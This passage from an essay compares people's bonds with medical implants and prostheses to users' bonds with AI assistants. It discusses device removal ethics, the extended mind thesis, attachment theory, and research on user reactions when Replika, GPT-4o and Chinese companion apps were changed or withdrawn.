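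The publications also contain little information about patients' psychological state. Vooijs and colleagues found that the studies describing psychological effects lacked a thorough assessment before implantation, except for a report on one patient. None of the 100 publications systematically evaluated patients before and after removal. Without a baseline, nobody can separate the distress caused by removal from the distress a patient already had.

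People who lose an implant may differ from those who keep one. In one study in the review, 14.7% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis had their spinal cord stimulator removed, compared with 8.8% of other patients. People whose stimulators were removed might therefore have worse mood on average than those who kept them, even if removal had harmed nobody.

Removal counts are also hard to interpret. Only three publications defined "explantation", and in 44 it could include changing a battery or refitting the system, after which the patient still had a working device. Sometimes a device was removed because the patient had recovered. Five studies reported the removal of spinal cord stimulators after the pain had completely gone, and another reported the removal of a brain stimulator after a patient's tics had stopped.

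Some people want to keep a device that has failed to treat their condition. The review describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator did not relieve her symptoms but made her noticeably happier. She asked her doctors to leave it on. A record of whether the treatment worked would not show what she would lose if it were turned off.

### Losing support but keeping the device

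An implant may stay in the body after its maker stops supporting it, even if people depend on it. The Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, gave some sight to people blinded by retinal disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images through a portable processor to electrodes on the retina, and the user saw patterns of light. More than 350 people had one. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), by the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, describes how the company dropped the product and nearly collapsed, leaving users with no reliable source of repairs or spare parts. The electrodes were still in their eyes, but users could lose their artificial sight if the processor broke.

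Autonomic Technologies made a stimulator for cluster headache, which causes attacks of extreme pain on one side of the head. Patients switched it on with a remote control when an attack began. The company closed in 2019, after more than 700 people had received the implant. In a 2022 article for Nature, the journalist Liam Drew described Markus Möllmann-Bohle, a German patient who, unlike most, could keep his system going, partly because he was an electrical engineer.

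Unlike Leggett, these users had no fixed date for surgery. Their devices could work for years or fail at any time, and removing a failed implant carries risks. Such cases are one reason ethicists have proposed exit plans for implants. They also show that people can be badly harmed by losing a device even if they have not incorporated it. Someone who loses the only treatment that stops their cluster headache attacks has reason to be distressed, whatever they think of the device.

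### Giving a device up by choice

Far more people choose to stop using a device than lose it or have it taken away. In *Predictors of assistive technology abandonment*, Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities and found that they had completely given up 29.3% of their assistive devices. The study measured device rejection, meaning the user's own decision to stop. Rejection was most common in the first year and after five years. It was also more likely when nobody had considered the user's opinion in choosing the device, when the device was easy to obtain or performed poorly, and when the user's needs had changed.

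Rejection rates for arm prostheses are roughly similar. *Upper limb prosthesis use and abandonment* (Biddiss and Chau, 2007) reviewed 25 years of studies and found that, on average, adults rejected 26% of body-powered prostheses and 23% of electric ones, while children rejected 45% and 35%. The more recent *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees*, by Salminger and colleagues, found a rate of 44% among the amputees surveyed. The higher figure does not prove that rejection has become more common, because samples and definitions differ between studies, but it gives no sign that better technology has solved the problem.

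These figures balance Leggett's story. People evidently do not always become attached to a device they are fitted with, even one that replaces a hand. Someone who puts a prosthesis in a cupboard after three months may never have felt that it was theirs, or may have found that they managed better without it.

The surveys counted devices that people had stopped using and did not measure grief. Some of those people were probably disappointed, especially if they gave up because of pain or poor fit. But they decided when to stop, and many could go back to the device if they changed their minds. Leggett could do neither, and her device worked. This comparison therefore cannot show whether her distress was due mainly to the strength of her attachment, the benefit she lost, or other people making the decision.

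### Symptoms, abilities and the sense of self

When surgeons remove a working implant, the symptoms it controlled can return, and at the same time the patient can lose abilities it provided and feel a change in their sense of who they are. All three happened to Leggett, which makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

When a device is removed, the returning symptoms can be dangerous regardless of how the person felt about it or whether it was part of their sense of self. After having a deep brain stimulator removed, a few people with Parkinson's disease have suffered a withdrawal syndrome in which the body loses control of functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. Vooijs and colleagues cite cases in which patients nearly died.

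With the implant, Leggett could bathe and bake safely, drive, and make decisions without worrying about how a seizure might affect her plans. She lost much of that when she lost the warnings. She also lost confidence. She had told Gilbert that with the device "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues list among "distorted perceptions of one's capacities". Someone who overestimates what they can do with a device may feel a bigger drop on losing it than their actual loss of function would explain.

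Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, divides the harm to Leggett similarly. She lost control over an important part of her mental life, her seizures returned, and she suffered pain and distress. He also contrasts her with Patient 3, who had a very similar implant in much the same place but felt estranged by it. He suggests the difference began with how each woman saw her epilepsy. Leggett accepted the diagnosis and trusted the device, whereas Patient 3 had rejected the diagnosis and came to reject the device too.

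Leggett went on missing the implant after the other losses had eased, which is the best reason to think that she also lost part of her sense of self. By 2021 she had no seizures and could often tell when one was coming, yet the thought of the device still made her cry. If she had missed only its function, her grief should have faded as she found another way to get the same result.

Her grief has other possible explanations, though. She spoke of the device partly as a companion, telling Kenneally, "We were calibrated together". People mourn companions for years without having thought of them as parts of themselves.

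Leggett's sense of being a new person may also have come from being well, regardless of the treatment. Kenneally describes a 2006 French study of people with brain stimulators. Two years after otherwise successful operations, 65% had seen their marriage or relationship break down, and 64% wanted to leave their careers. Gilbert suspects that people like these had built their lives around an illness and no longer knew how to live once it was under control. A pill that stopped Leggett's seizures might also have made her feel like a new person, and she might have felt that she was losing herself if its manufacturer had gone bankrupt.

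The trial cannot separate the effect of the device from the effect of good health, because Leggett gained and lost the two together. Patients 1, 2 and 5 felt more confident with the implant but did not describe it as part of themselves, which is weak evidence that benefit alone is not enough to make someone see a device that way. But Leggett may simply have benefited much more than they did.

### Is there a right to keep the device?

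Some ethicists argue that removing Leggett's implant violated a right to psychological continuity. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed this right in 2017, among other new human rights relating to brain technology. It would protect a person's identity, and the continuity of their habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, from changes that other people make without consent. Ienca, Gilbert and the neurologist Mark Cook later applied it to Leggett. They argued that the implant had helped create a new person, and that the earlier person's consent to implantation could not replace the new person's consent to removal. Ienca told a journalist that, except when medically necessary, removing such a device without consent is like taking out an organ.

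The argument depends on two claims, and critics have disputed both. The first is that the device had become part of Leggett. The second is that removing it damaged her identity in a way that a right should prevent.

The second claim depends on what identity means. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Negative Dimension*, trace the phrase "psychological continuity" to philosophers who asked what makes someone the same person over time. The most influential answer is Derek Parfit's. Memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and traits of character connect a person at one time to a person at another. Connections over a day are strong if there are at least half as many as nearly everyone keeps from each day to the next. The same person survives if strong connections form an overlapping chain. If nearly everyone keeps at least 1,000 connections from one day to the next, the chain would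 break only if a person kept fewer than 500 on some day.

By that standard, hardly any brain implant threatens continuity. The philosopher Jonathan Pugh makes this objection about deep brain stimulation. He argues that people can lose many connections and remain the same person, and that there is little evidence that stimulation typically has such sweeping effects. The objection seems even stronger for the removal of an implant that only gave warnings. Leggett remembered the device, still loved her husband and still wanted the things she had wanted the week before, and without such connections she could not have mourned the implant.

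Ligthart and colleagues find the philosopher Marya Schechtman's account more promising. In her view, people form their identity by understanding their life as a story. They must be able to explain how its main events are connected, and the story must broadly fit the facts. This kind of identity comes in degrees, so an event can damage it without the person ceasing to exist. The account fits what Leggett described much better. It also explains why force matters, because people find it harder to see a change as part of their own story when somebody else imposed it.

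But it makes for a weaker right. Leggett's remark about what she had gained suggests that she did eventually fit the loss into her story, and counselling might have helped her do so sooner. Many events also disrupt people's stories without anyone having committed a crime. Ligthart and colleagues, who write about criminal justice, point out that a prison sentence can change how people see themselves, sometimes deliberately, and that we do not usually think imprisonment is wrong for that reason. A disrupted story is therefore a harm to weigh against other considerations rather than a violation in itself.

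The claim that the device was part of Leggett often rests on the extended mind thesis, the idea that objects outside the head can be parts of a person's mind. The standard example is Otto, a man with dementia who writes down everything he needs to remember. According to the thesis, his notebook is part of his mind if it does for him what memory does for other people. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) ask what would follow from the thesis, without defending it. Tearing a page out of the notebook could then infringe Otto's right to mental integrity, as altering the memories in his brain would. The right might protect a device like Leggett's, but it might also protect a smartphone, and it would cover so much that interference with brain implants would no longer be a special threat.

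Cassinadri argues that the right should cover only devices that have become part of the self, which requires at least that the user feels they have incorporated the device. Leggett's implant would qualify and Patient 3's would not, which seems right. But protection would then depend on a feeling that the maker cannot observe and that may take months to develop. In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) avoid relying on one theory of the mind by examining the case both on the view that the mind extends into the device and on the view that it does not.

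People who join a trial may sign a consent form that says the device will be removed at the end. *Consent in flux* argues that this consent can be valid but doesn't settle whether the device should be removed years later, because nobody can know beforehand what it will be like to live with an implant and then lose it. One objection is that people are allowed to bind their future selves, for instance through an advance directive about medical care. *Consent in flux* replies that doctors don't normally enforce a directive against a patient who is still competent and has changed their mind.

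That reply seems right, but it gives Leggett only a right to refuse an operation, not a right to a new battery. She would have that second right only if someone owed her continuing support, and ethicists disagree about whether researchers do. Some think researchers have a duty not to abandon people who took surgical risks for science. Others fear that nobody could afford to run trials if every participant were entitled to lifelong support.

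It is not clear that Leggett's implant was removed by force. Cassinadri and Ienca call the removal non-voluntary, while Vooijs and colleagues note that she eventually consented. Both descriptions are understandable, since her alternative was to keep an implant that would soon stop working and that nobody would maintain. Vooijs and colleagues also think Gilbert's broader criticism of "forced explantation" overlooks doctors' duty to avoid unnecessary harm, which can be a good reason to recommend removal.

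Finally, a new right may be unnecessary. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argues that existing rights, such as those to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought, already cover the main threats. In *The ethics of explantation*, Hansson (2021) rejects the assumption that ownership is the only way to protect patients' control over their implants.

The case against removing Leggett's implant rests mainly on bodily integrity. A surgeon may not normally operate on a competent adult who refuses, whether or not the implant has become part of her. Retiring an AI model involves no surgery, so a user who objects cannot rely on that protection. They would have to show that the company owed them continued access or that losing the model seriously harmed them, and the claim of harm would depend on what kind of bond they had with it.

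## Working out what kind of bond a user has with an assistant

A prosthesis is more likely to feel like part of its user when the user controls it and it responds promptly and consistently, is there when needed, suits the person, and sits where a limb should be. Assistants meet only some of these conditions, so only some parts of embodiment can carry over to them.

### The conditions for embodiment, one at a time

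A prosthetic hand closes when its user decides to close it, but someone who asks an assistant for a polite letter refusing a rent increase controls only the aim, and the assistant picks the words. On the comparator model, people feel that they did something when the result matches their prediction. A user can predict the gist of a letter but not every word. The sense of agency should therefore be strong when an assistant tidies up a sentence and weak when it writes an essay from a one-line request.

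There is a little evidence for this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. Those who used the language model felt the least ownership of their essays. The study was small, and a published comment has criticised its analysis. Control over the output may not be essential anyway. Leggett's NeuroVista implant only gave warnings, which she could not steer, but she still came to regard it as herself.

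Most replies take a second or more, and long ones can take minutes. That is far too slow for a limb, although the limits may be looser for events outside the body. A short pause before an answer is normal in conversation, so a voice assistant's timing may make it seem more like a person on the telephone than a hand. Autocomplete, which finishes a sentence as the user types, is more likely to feel like the user's own action.

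Assistants are less consistent than most devices. They can give different answers to the same question, and in the research that Margondai and colleagues review, language models tended to express 80 to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. Newer models may do better. Being able to predict where the assistant will fail probably matters more to a user. A translator who has learned that an assistant handles contracts well but invents idioms can rely on it for contracts.

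An assistant on a phone is available for more of the day than many prostheses, which people take off at night. But it needs a connection, an account and a company that keeps running the model, and the user has no say in whether the company does so.

Assistants can also fit a person closely. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou discuss assistants that read their user's email, calendar and location. Such an assistant is supposed to avoid surprising the user, who should recognise its actions as ones they could have taken themselves. A prosthesis user wants something similar from a hand. However, Schiller and colleagues also argue that generated text tends towards an average that rarely reflects the person who asked for it. Good fit is also ambiguous evidence about the kind of bond, because an old friend fits a person well too.

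Assistants clearly do not meet the condition of bodily location. Connecting one to a robotic arm would not change this, because the user might feel ownership of the arm but would have no reason to feel ownership of the software.

Bodily ownership cannot carry over from prostheses to AI assistants, but a sense of agency can, at least over results that the user asked for and roughly foresaw. Practised skill can also carry over, such as knowing how to phrase a request and which parts of the answer to check. So can expectations. For example, someone may agree to translate a report by Friday because their self-model already includes what the assistant can do. But people also develop skills and expectations with spreadsheets, which few would call part of themselves. Finding these things in a user therefore shows only that incorporation is possible.

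### The extended mind

The extended mind thesis, which some ethicists apply to Leggett's implant, might also cover assistants, since it does not require an object to be part of the body. Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed it in *The extended mind*. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in one's head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button to rotate it on screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so pressing it serves the same purpose as rotating the shape mentally. Clark and Chalmers conclude that when part of the world does something that everyone would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

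Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. If the notebook had listed 51st Street, he would have believed that instead, although nothing inside his head would be different.

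Four features make Otto's case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds.
4. He endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the fourth is necessary. An obvious objection is that somebody could take the notebook away. They reply that Inga's memory is not perfectly safe either, since she could get drunk or a surgeon could tamper with her brain.

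The word "extended" is confusing here, because a device that merely extends the self remains a tool. Otto's notebook is closer to being incorporated, but the thesis is about what the notebook does, whereas incorporation depends on what its user takes it to be. Otto might think of it as just a notebook. Even if the thesis is true of an assistant, then, it does not follow that users will grieve when the assistant is gone, only that they will know less or be able to do less. Clark and Chalmers do conclude that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

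### Whether an assistant can be part of its user's mind

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their criteria for being part of a user's mind, unless the user was unusually reliant on it, skilled and trusting. Many users of assistants now fit that description. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark is optimistic and argues that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". *AI as IA* (2025) sets out a similar argument about Theodore, an imaginary man with an AI adviser on ethical questions. The argument is that if the adviser is part of his mind, its moral reasoning is authentically his.

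An assistant's memory is the layer most like Otto's notebook. If a user has told the assistant their blood type, their sister's address and how they like their reports laid out, they endorsed those facts when they entered them and can easily retrieve them. But they cannot have already endorsed an answer generated from the model weights, because they have never seen it before.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model can itself be an extended system. They built Digital Andy, a GPT model connected to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, an app finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Their answer is mostly no, because Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model just receives what the app has found. Not all three philosophers think this difference matters much.

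Smart and colleagues make two arguments that help with human users. The first is about people who could manage without the assistant. Suppose Inga also carries a notebook and looks up the museum's address in it, although she could have remembered it. Smart and colleagues see no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's, provided that she acts on what she reads there. By the same reasoning, a user who could have written a letter unaided may still have an extended mind while using the assistant. The second argument is about who starts the process. A user who asks a question is like Otto opening his notebook. An assistant that offers information unasked is less like the notebook, but Smart and colleagues think a helper who anticipated Otto's needs might still count as part of his extended mind.

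One serious objection is that an assistant, unlike a notebook, produces outputs of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements during a match. The player may feel absorbed in the game, as if the racket were part of the arm, without noticing how the racket anticipates and alters the stroke. Feeling at one with the racket therefore does not show that the player produced the stroke. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think working with generative AI is closer to thinking with other people than to using a notebook, though not quite the same as either.

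Clark and Chalmers could accept this, because they allow that other people can be part of someone's mind. Their examples include a secretary, and a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes. But this doesn't help much in identifying the bond, because someone whose secretary dies loses another person and may also lose part of their own memory.

Other people can also change an assistant. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone had tampered with his notebook. Their point about the surgeon shows only that the possibility of tampering does not matter, whereas companies routinely do revise assistants. A fairer comparison would be an Otto whose stationer rewrites some of the pages every few months in a good imitation of his handwriting. It would be odd to call the whole notebook his memory, though the untouched pages might still qualify.

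Margondai and colleagues object that nobody should automatically endorse what a language model produces. Otto does not check his notebook, but a sensible user checks an assistant, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". They prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", which does not require automatic endorsement. Without a change like this, the 1998 conditions have the strange result that an assistant extends only a careless user's mind. Clark's own advice makes the problem worse, because according to *Doom Researching* (2026) he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning that people should choose carefully which thinking they hand over and check that doing so does not weaken their own.

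This objection seems right about advice and essays, but less so about routine uses. People do not endorse everything in their own memory either, and sometimes go back to check that they locked the door. Someone who has seen an assistant spell their colleagues' names correctly in hundreds of messages may reasonably stop checking the names but keep checking the figures. The extended mind argument then applies only to the names.

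### Attachment to someone else

The main rival account is that users are attached to something they experience as another individual. It draws on attachment theory, which the psychologist John Bowlby developed to explain infants' ties to the people who look after them. Bowlby described a system that monitors whether a protective figure is available and prompts the child to seek that figure out when the child no longer feels secure enough. Danger, tiredness, illness or an unfamiliar place can trigger this.

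Mary Ainsworth, who extended attachment theory, distinguished attachment from the broader class of affectional bonds. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, set out her criteria. An affectional bond lasts, matters emotionally and is with a particular individual whom no other can replace. The person wants to stay close to that individual and is distressed when separated from them against their will. The bond is an attachment only if the person also goes to the other for comfort (a "safe haven") and gains enough security from them to explore (a "secure base").

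Julian De Freitas argues in a May 2026 working paper that AI companions can meet this standard. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, he finds evidence of all four behaviours that mark attachment: staying close to the companion, feeling distress at separation, using it as a safe haven, and using it as a secure base. In one study, 14 Replika users made talking to their companion part of daily routines such as lunch and going to bed. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirm the user and pose little risk of rejection. They also seem to need care, so users can come to feel responsible for them.

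Khan and Blagrove argue that time spent together is a poor sign of a bond, because early research on infants found that the person a baby became attached to was not reliably the one who did most of the caring. In their view, to show that a bond is with a particular partner, researchers have to offer an alternative and see which one the person chooses. To show attachment, they have to observe what the person does when distressed. Hardly anyone studying robots has done this. In one review of 30 studies of attachment to robots, all 30 relied on subjective measures and 16 lasted less than a day. Affectionate language is also weak evidence, since people even name their robot vacuum cleaners.

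Khan and Blagrove accept that some people show parts of an affectional bond. Some bomb-disposal operators have turned down an identical new robot because they wanted their own repaired, although nothing in their work encourages them to treat the robot as a companion. Khan and Blagrove also point to the grief users feel when a companion app shuts down.

The dispute over the word "attachment" may not matter much for predicting distress, because an affectional bond already includes distress at separation and resistance to a substitute. Attachment adds seeking comfort from the other party. If a user turns to a companion whenever they are upset, its withdrawal both upsets them and removes their usual source of comfort.

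Two of Ainsworth's criteria, wanting something close by and being distressed at losing it, do little to distinguish a companion from a part of the self, because people feel both about their hearing aids. Seeking comfort is more informative, but not conclusive, since Leggett compared her implant to a teddy bear. The clearest sign of a companion may be that the user cares for it in return, since few people worry about their prosthesis's feelings.

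Adult attachment questionnaires can mislead here. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains that the usual ones measure anxiety and avoidance. These describe how a person tends to behave in close relationships, so a high anxiety score does not show that the person has a bond with a chatbot.

The attachment account fits better than the extended mind with what people have said publicly about losing an assistant. It also explains why we would expect assistants to differ from notebooks. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) observe in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that language models adapt to what people write, simulate empathy and feel reciprocal. But the account doesn't cover a user who feels no affection for an assistant and discovers, when it is gone, that they can no longer do their job.

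### An arm that moves by itself

Some prostheses may soon be partly like a body part and partly like another agent. Engineers are developing artificial limbs that make some movements on their own, because it is hard to read a user's exact intentions from their muscles or brain. *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment* (Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could embody such a limb.

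Nineteen male students, none of them amputees, wore a headset that showed them a body with a robotic left forearm. A brace kept their real left elbow straight. When a purple ball appeared, they moved their upper arm towards it, and once the elbow was near enough, the robotic forearm bent towards the ball by itself. The students made 15 reaches in a row at each of six speeds, with the bend taking between an eighth of a second and four seconds, then went through all the speeds again. After every set, they rated how much the movements had seemed to be their own (agency) and how much the arm had felt like their own left arm (ownership).

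Both ratings were highest when the movement took one second, and reliably higher than at the fastest or slowest speed. They were also higher at half a second than at either extreme. People take about one second to reach for something at their own pace, so the arm may have felt most like theirs when it moved as they would have.

The students also rated the arm as though it were a separate robot. They found it most uncomfortable at the fastest speed and more competent at one second than at two or four. Speed had no reliable effect on ratings of its warmth. These results show that people can rate one object in both ways, and that a single change in its behaviour can alter both sets of ratings. They do not show that the students spontaneously saw the arm as somebody else, because the researchers asked for both kinds of rating.

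The experiment had no condition in which the students moved the forearm themselves, so it cannot show how much embodiment people lose when an arm acts on its own. It also measured agency and ownership with only one question each. And the students kept some control, because they could adjust where the fingertip landed by moving the upper arm.

The ball is probably the most useful part of the experiment for understanding assistants. The students could always see it, so they knew what the arm was about to do, and Hapuarachchi and colleagues think this helped them to embody the arm. In earlier experiments, people more strongly embodied a limb that someone else was moving if its movements were predictable. An assistant resembles this arm when it carries out a small task its user has just set, in a way the user expects, but not when it asks how yesterday's interview went, because the user did not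 choose the subject.

### Questions that separate the three bonds

The LLM-D12 questionnaire is the closest thing to a ready-made test. Users rate twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six measure instrumental dependency, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The other six measure relationship dependency, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) gave the Spanish version to 386 people in Spain and found that the answers separated into these two groups. Everyone in the sample either used a language model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so the results do not show how common dependency is.

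Several other scales adapt questions about addiction. Tran and colleagues object that someone who uses an assistant heavily to save time and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness could get the same score. The LLM-D12 has this problem too if only the total is reported, so its instrumental and relationship halves should be read separately. The scoring instructions in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) add the two halves together, so a person with 31 for instrumental and 8 for relationship dependency gets the same total, 39, as a person with 9 and 30.

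Neither half measures incorporation. The statement about confidence comes closest, but a person might agree with it only because the assistant gives good advice. The agency statements in the Prosthesis Embodiment Scale would not establish incorporation either, since people also feel in control of ordinary tools. Khan and Blagrove propose a four-question procedure, but it classifies only social ties and requires experiments.

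An interview can fill some of the gap. The questions below are based on how the three bonds differ, though nobody has tested them as a set.

| Question | Functional dependence | Incorporation | Interpersonal attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an equally good assistant with all your notes replaced this one tonight, what would happen? | "I'd have to learn its quirks" | "I'd feel clumsy for a while" | "It wouldn't be him" |
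| When do you turn to it? | When a particular task comes up | Without really deciding to | When upset, or with news to tell |
| Who did the last piece of work? | "It drafted it and I checked it" | "I did" | "We did", or "she helped me" |
| What can you do that you couldn't do a year ago? | Lists tasks that need the assistant | Lists them as personal abilities | Often nothing in particular |
| Do you ever worry about it? | Only about the price or an outage | About being without it | About how it feels or what will become of it |

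No single answer is decisive. "I did" may be a habit of speech, or an attempt to hide how much the assistant contributed. The question about a replacement is probably the most useful, because users with each of the three bonds should answer it differently. But people are not always good at predicting their own reactions, so it is better to observe their choices where possible. Going back to a familiar persona after a bad day, when a more capable assistant is open in the next window, is better evidence of a bond with the persona than what the user says about it.

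Three invented users show how the answers might be read.

Owen is a programmer who has an assistant write and test code for most of the working day. He has changed assistants three times in a year, each time because a better one came out, and he says things like "it wrote the tests". He scores 31 for instrumental dependency and 8 for relationship dependency. His bond is functional dependence. If the company retires his model, he should recover after an irritating week of adjusting his instructions, provided the replacement is as good. However, in one answer he lists a programming language among his skills, though he has never written a line of it unaided. If he has incorporated that ability, he may not notice until he has to work without an assistant, and he will then feel less competent than he thought he was.

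Carol talks every evening to a persona she calls Edmund. She tells him about her day, particularly when it has gone badly, and feels guilty if she misses an evening. She tried another, cleverer app but gave it up within a week. Her scores are 9 and 30, so her total is the same as Owen's. She has an interpersonal attachment, and if Edmund's model is retired she will probably grieve, even though the app, her notes and the old conversations will still be there. Offering her a more capable model would not address that loss. Whether she would accept Edmund's persona running on a different model depends on what she thinks Edmund is, and she may not know until she tries it.

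Hamid has had a stroke and struggles to find words, although he knows what he means. He types two or three, the assistant suggests a sentence, and he accepts it or tries again. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a similar exchange between people, in which a speaker is stuck for a word, a colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it as exactly what they meant. Hamid says "I wrote to my sister", and he is probably right. The steps are short, he can tell at once whether a sentence says what he intended, and over two years the assistant has adapted to how he phrases things. His scores, 33 and 10, are similar to Owen's, but he has very likely incorporated the assistant as well as depending on it.

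Of the three, Hamid's position is closest to that of someone with a prosthesis or an implant. If the assistant disappeared, he would immediately be unable to write to his doctor or his bank, which would harm him whether or not he felt the assistant was part of him. A replacement would quickly restore most of this ability, but for a while his messages might not sound like him, and he would have to reject many more suggestions before finding one he accepted as his own.

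## How users reacted when assistants were changed or withdrawn

Owen, Carol and Hamid are invented, but at least four times since 2023, companies have changed or withdrawn assistants that real people were attached to. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of posts about these events, and a few researchers and journalists have questioned users directly. We can use their findings to check which of the three bonds people describe when they lose an assistant.

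### Replika, Soulmate, GPT-4o and the Chinese companions

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that had joined in now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version.

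Soulmate, another companion app, closed altogether later in 2023. Its users knew in advance, so they had time to prepare.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Wu records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. OpenAI announced the model's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

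The most recent case is in China, where ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down their custom companions on 15 July 2026, as new rules on emotional dependence took effect. These were characters whose personality, voice and history users could write. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Qwen's companions disappeared at once, while Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app. Doubao alone had more than eight million such characters in May 2024, according to the latest published figure.

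These users lost different things. Replika's users still had their companion, but it now rejected their advances. Soulmate's users lost the whole service. GPT-4o's users kept ChatGPT and their old conversations, and in August 2025 they soon got the model back. If reactions depended only on how much software disappeared, Replika's users would have been the least upset.

### Reddit posts before and after an update

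A 2026 study by De Freitas and his colleagues, whose main results Boles reports, compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates, Replika's in February 2023 and ChatGPT's in August 2025. It covered 54,861 posts. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Sadness and anger about loss became more common in both.

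A before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a collection of sad posts, because every forum always contains some. The 2024 paper, which covers only Replika, also reports that negativity did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. So the reaction was not seasonal, and not every update causes one.

The size of the rise is less certain. For the 2024 paper, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. Their daily averages imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the update and 38% after it. The later study found the same level after the update but a much lower level before it, perhaps because it used a different sample or classified posts differently.

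The number of forum posts per day also roughly quadrupled, from about 93 to about 374, and even positive posts more than doubled. Some of the change in mood may therefore come from people who rarely posted but did so now because they were angry, rather than from regular posters becoming unhappier.

Not all of the unhappiness was grief. After the Replika update, sadness was the most common emotion, at about 43 posts a day, but surprise, fear and anger each accounted for 30 or more, and the differences between these and sadness could have been due to chance. The ChatGPT figures are even harder to interpret as grief, because the negative posts would also include any complaints that GPT-5 wrote worse code than its predecessor.

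Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also used terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". These percentages don't apply to all posts or to all users, and using such a term doesn't show that the writer was mentally ill at the time. For example, one person in Lai's collection wrote that GPT-4o had "saved me from anxiety and depression", but didn't say that either had returned.

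### What the #keep4o posts were about

Lai's study covers 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag in the first days of the protest, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two coders read each post. About 27% expressed relational attachment, 13% instrumental dependency and 6% both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the ten codes. Only 381 accounts wrote the posts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them.

The 13% overstates how common lost work was. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were coded for productivity. Most of the rest of the instrumental group must have come from a code called "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, confident and understood, as a user might also feel with a good friend.

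Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model people were trying to save, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to what OpenAI had done. The table shows these reasons and the bond each suggests. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a post could have two reasons.

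| Reason | Share of the 22,879 posts giving one | Bond it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 37% | Interpersonal attachment |
| Interaction style and response quality | 31% | Attachment or functional dependence |
| User rights and legitimacy | 29% | None in particular |
| Lack of equivalent alternatives | 28% | Any of the three |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% | None in particular |
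| Personalised support and collaborative history | 11% | Mainly functional dependence |
| Other | 2% | Unknown |

The sorting of posts by reason is only moderately reliable. Wu had one person and five language models recode 200 posts. The person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for personalised support and collaborative history, the category that matters most for functional dependence.

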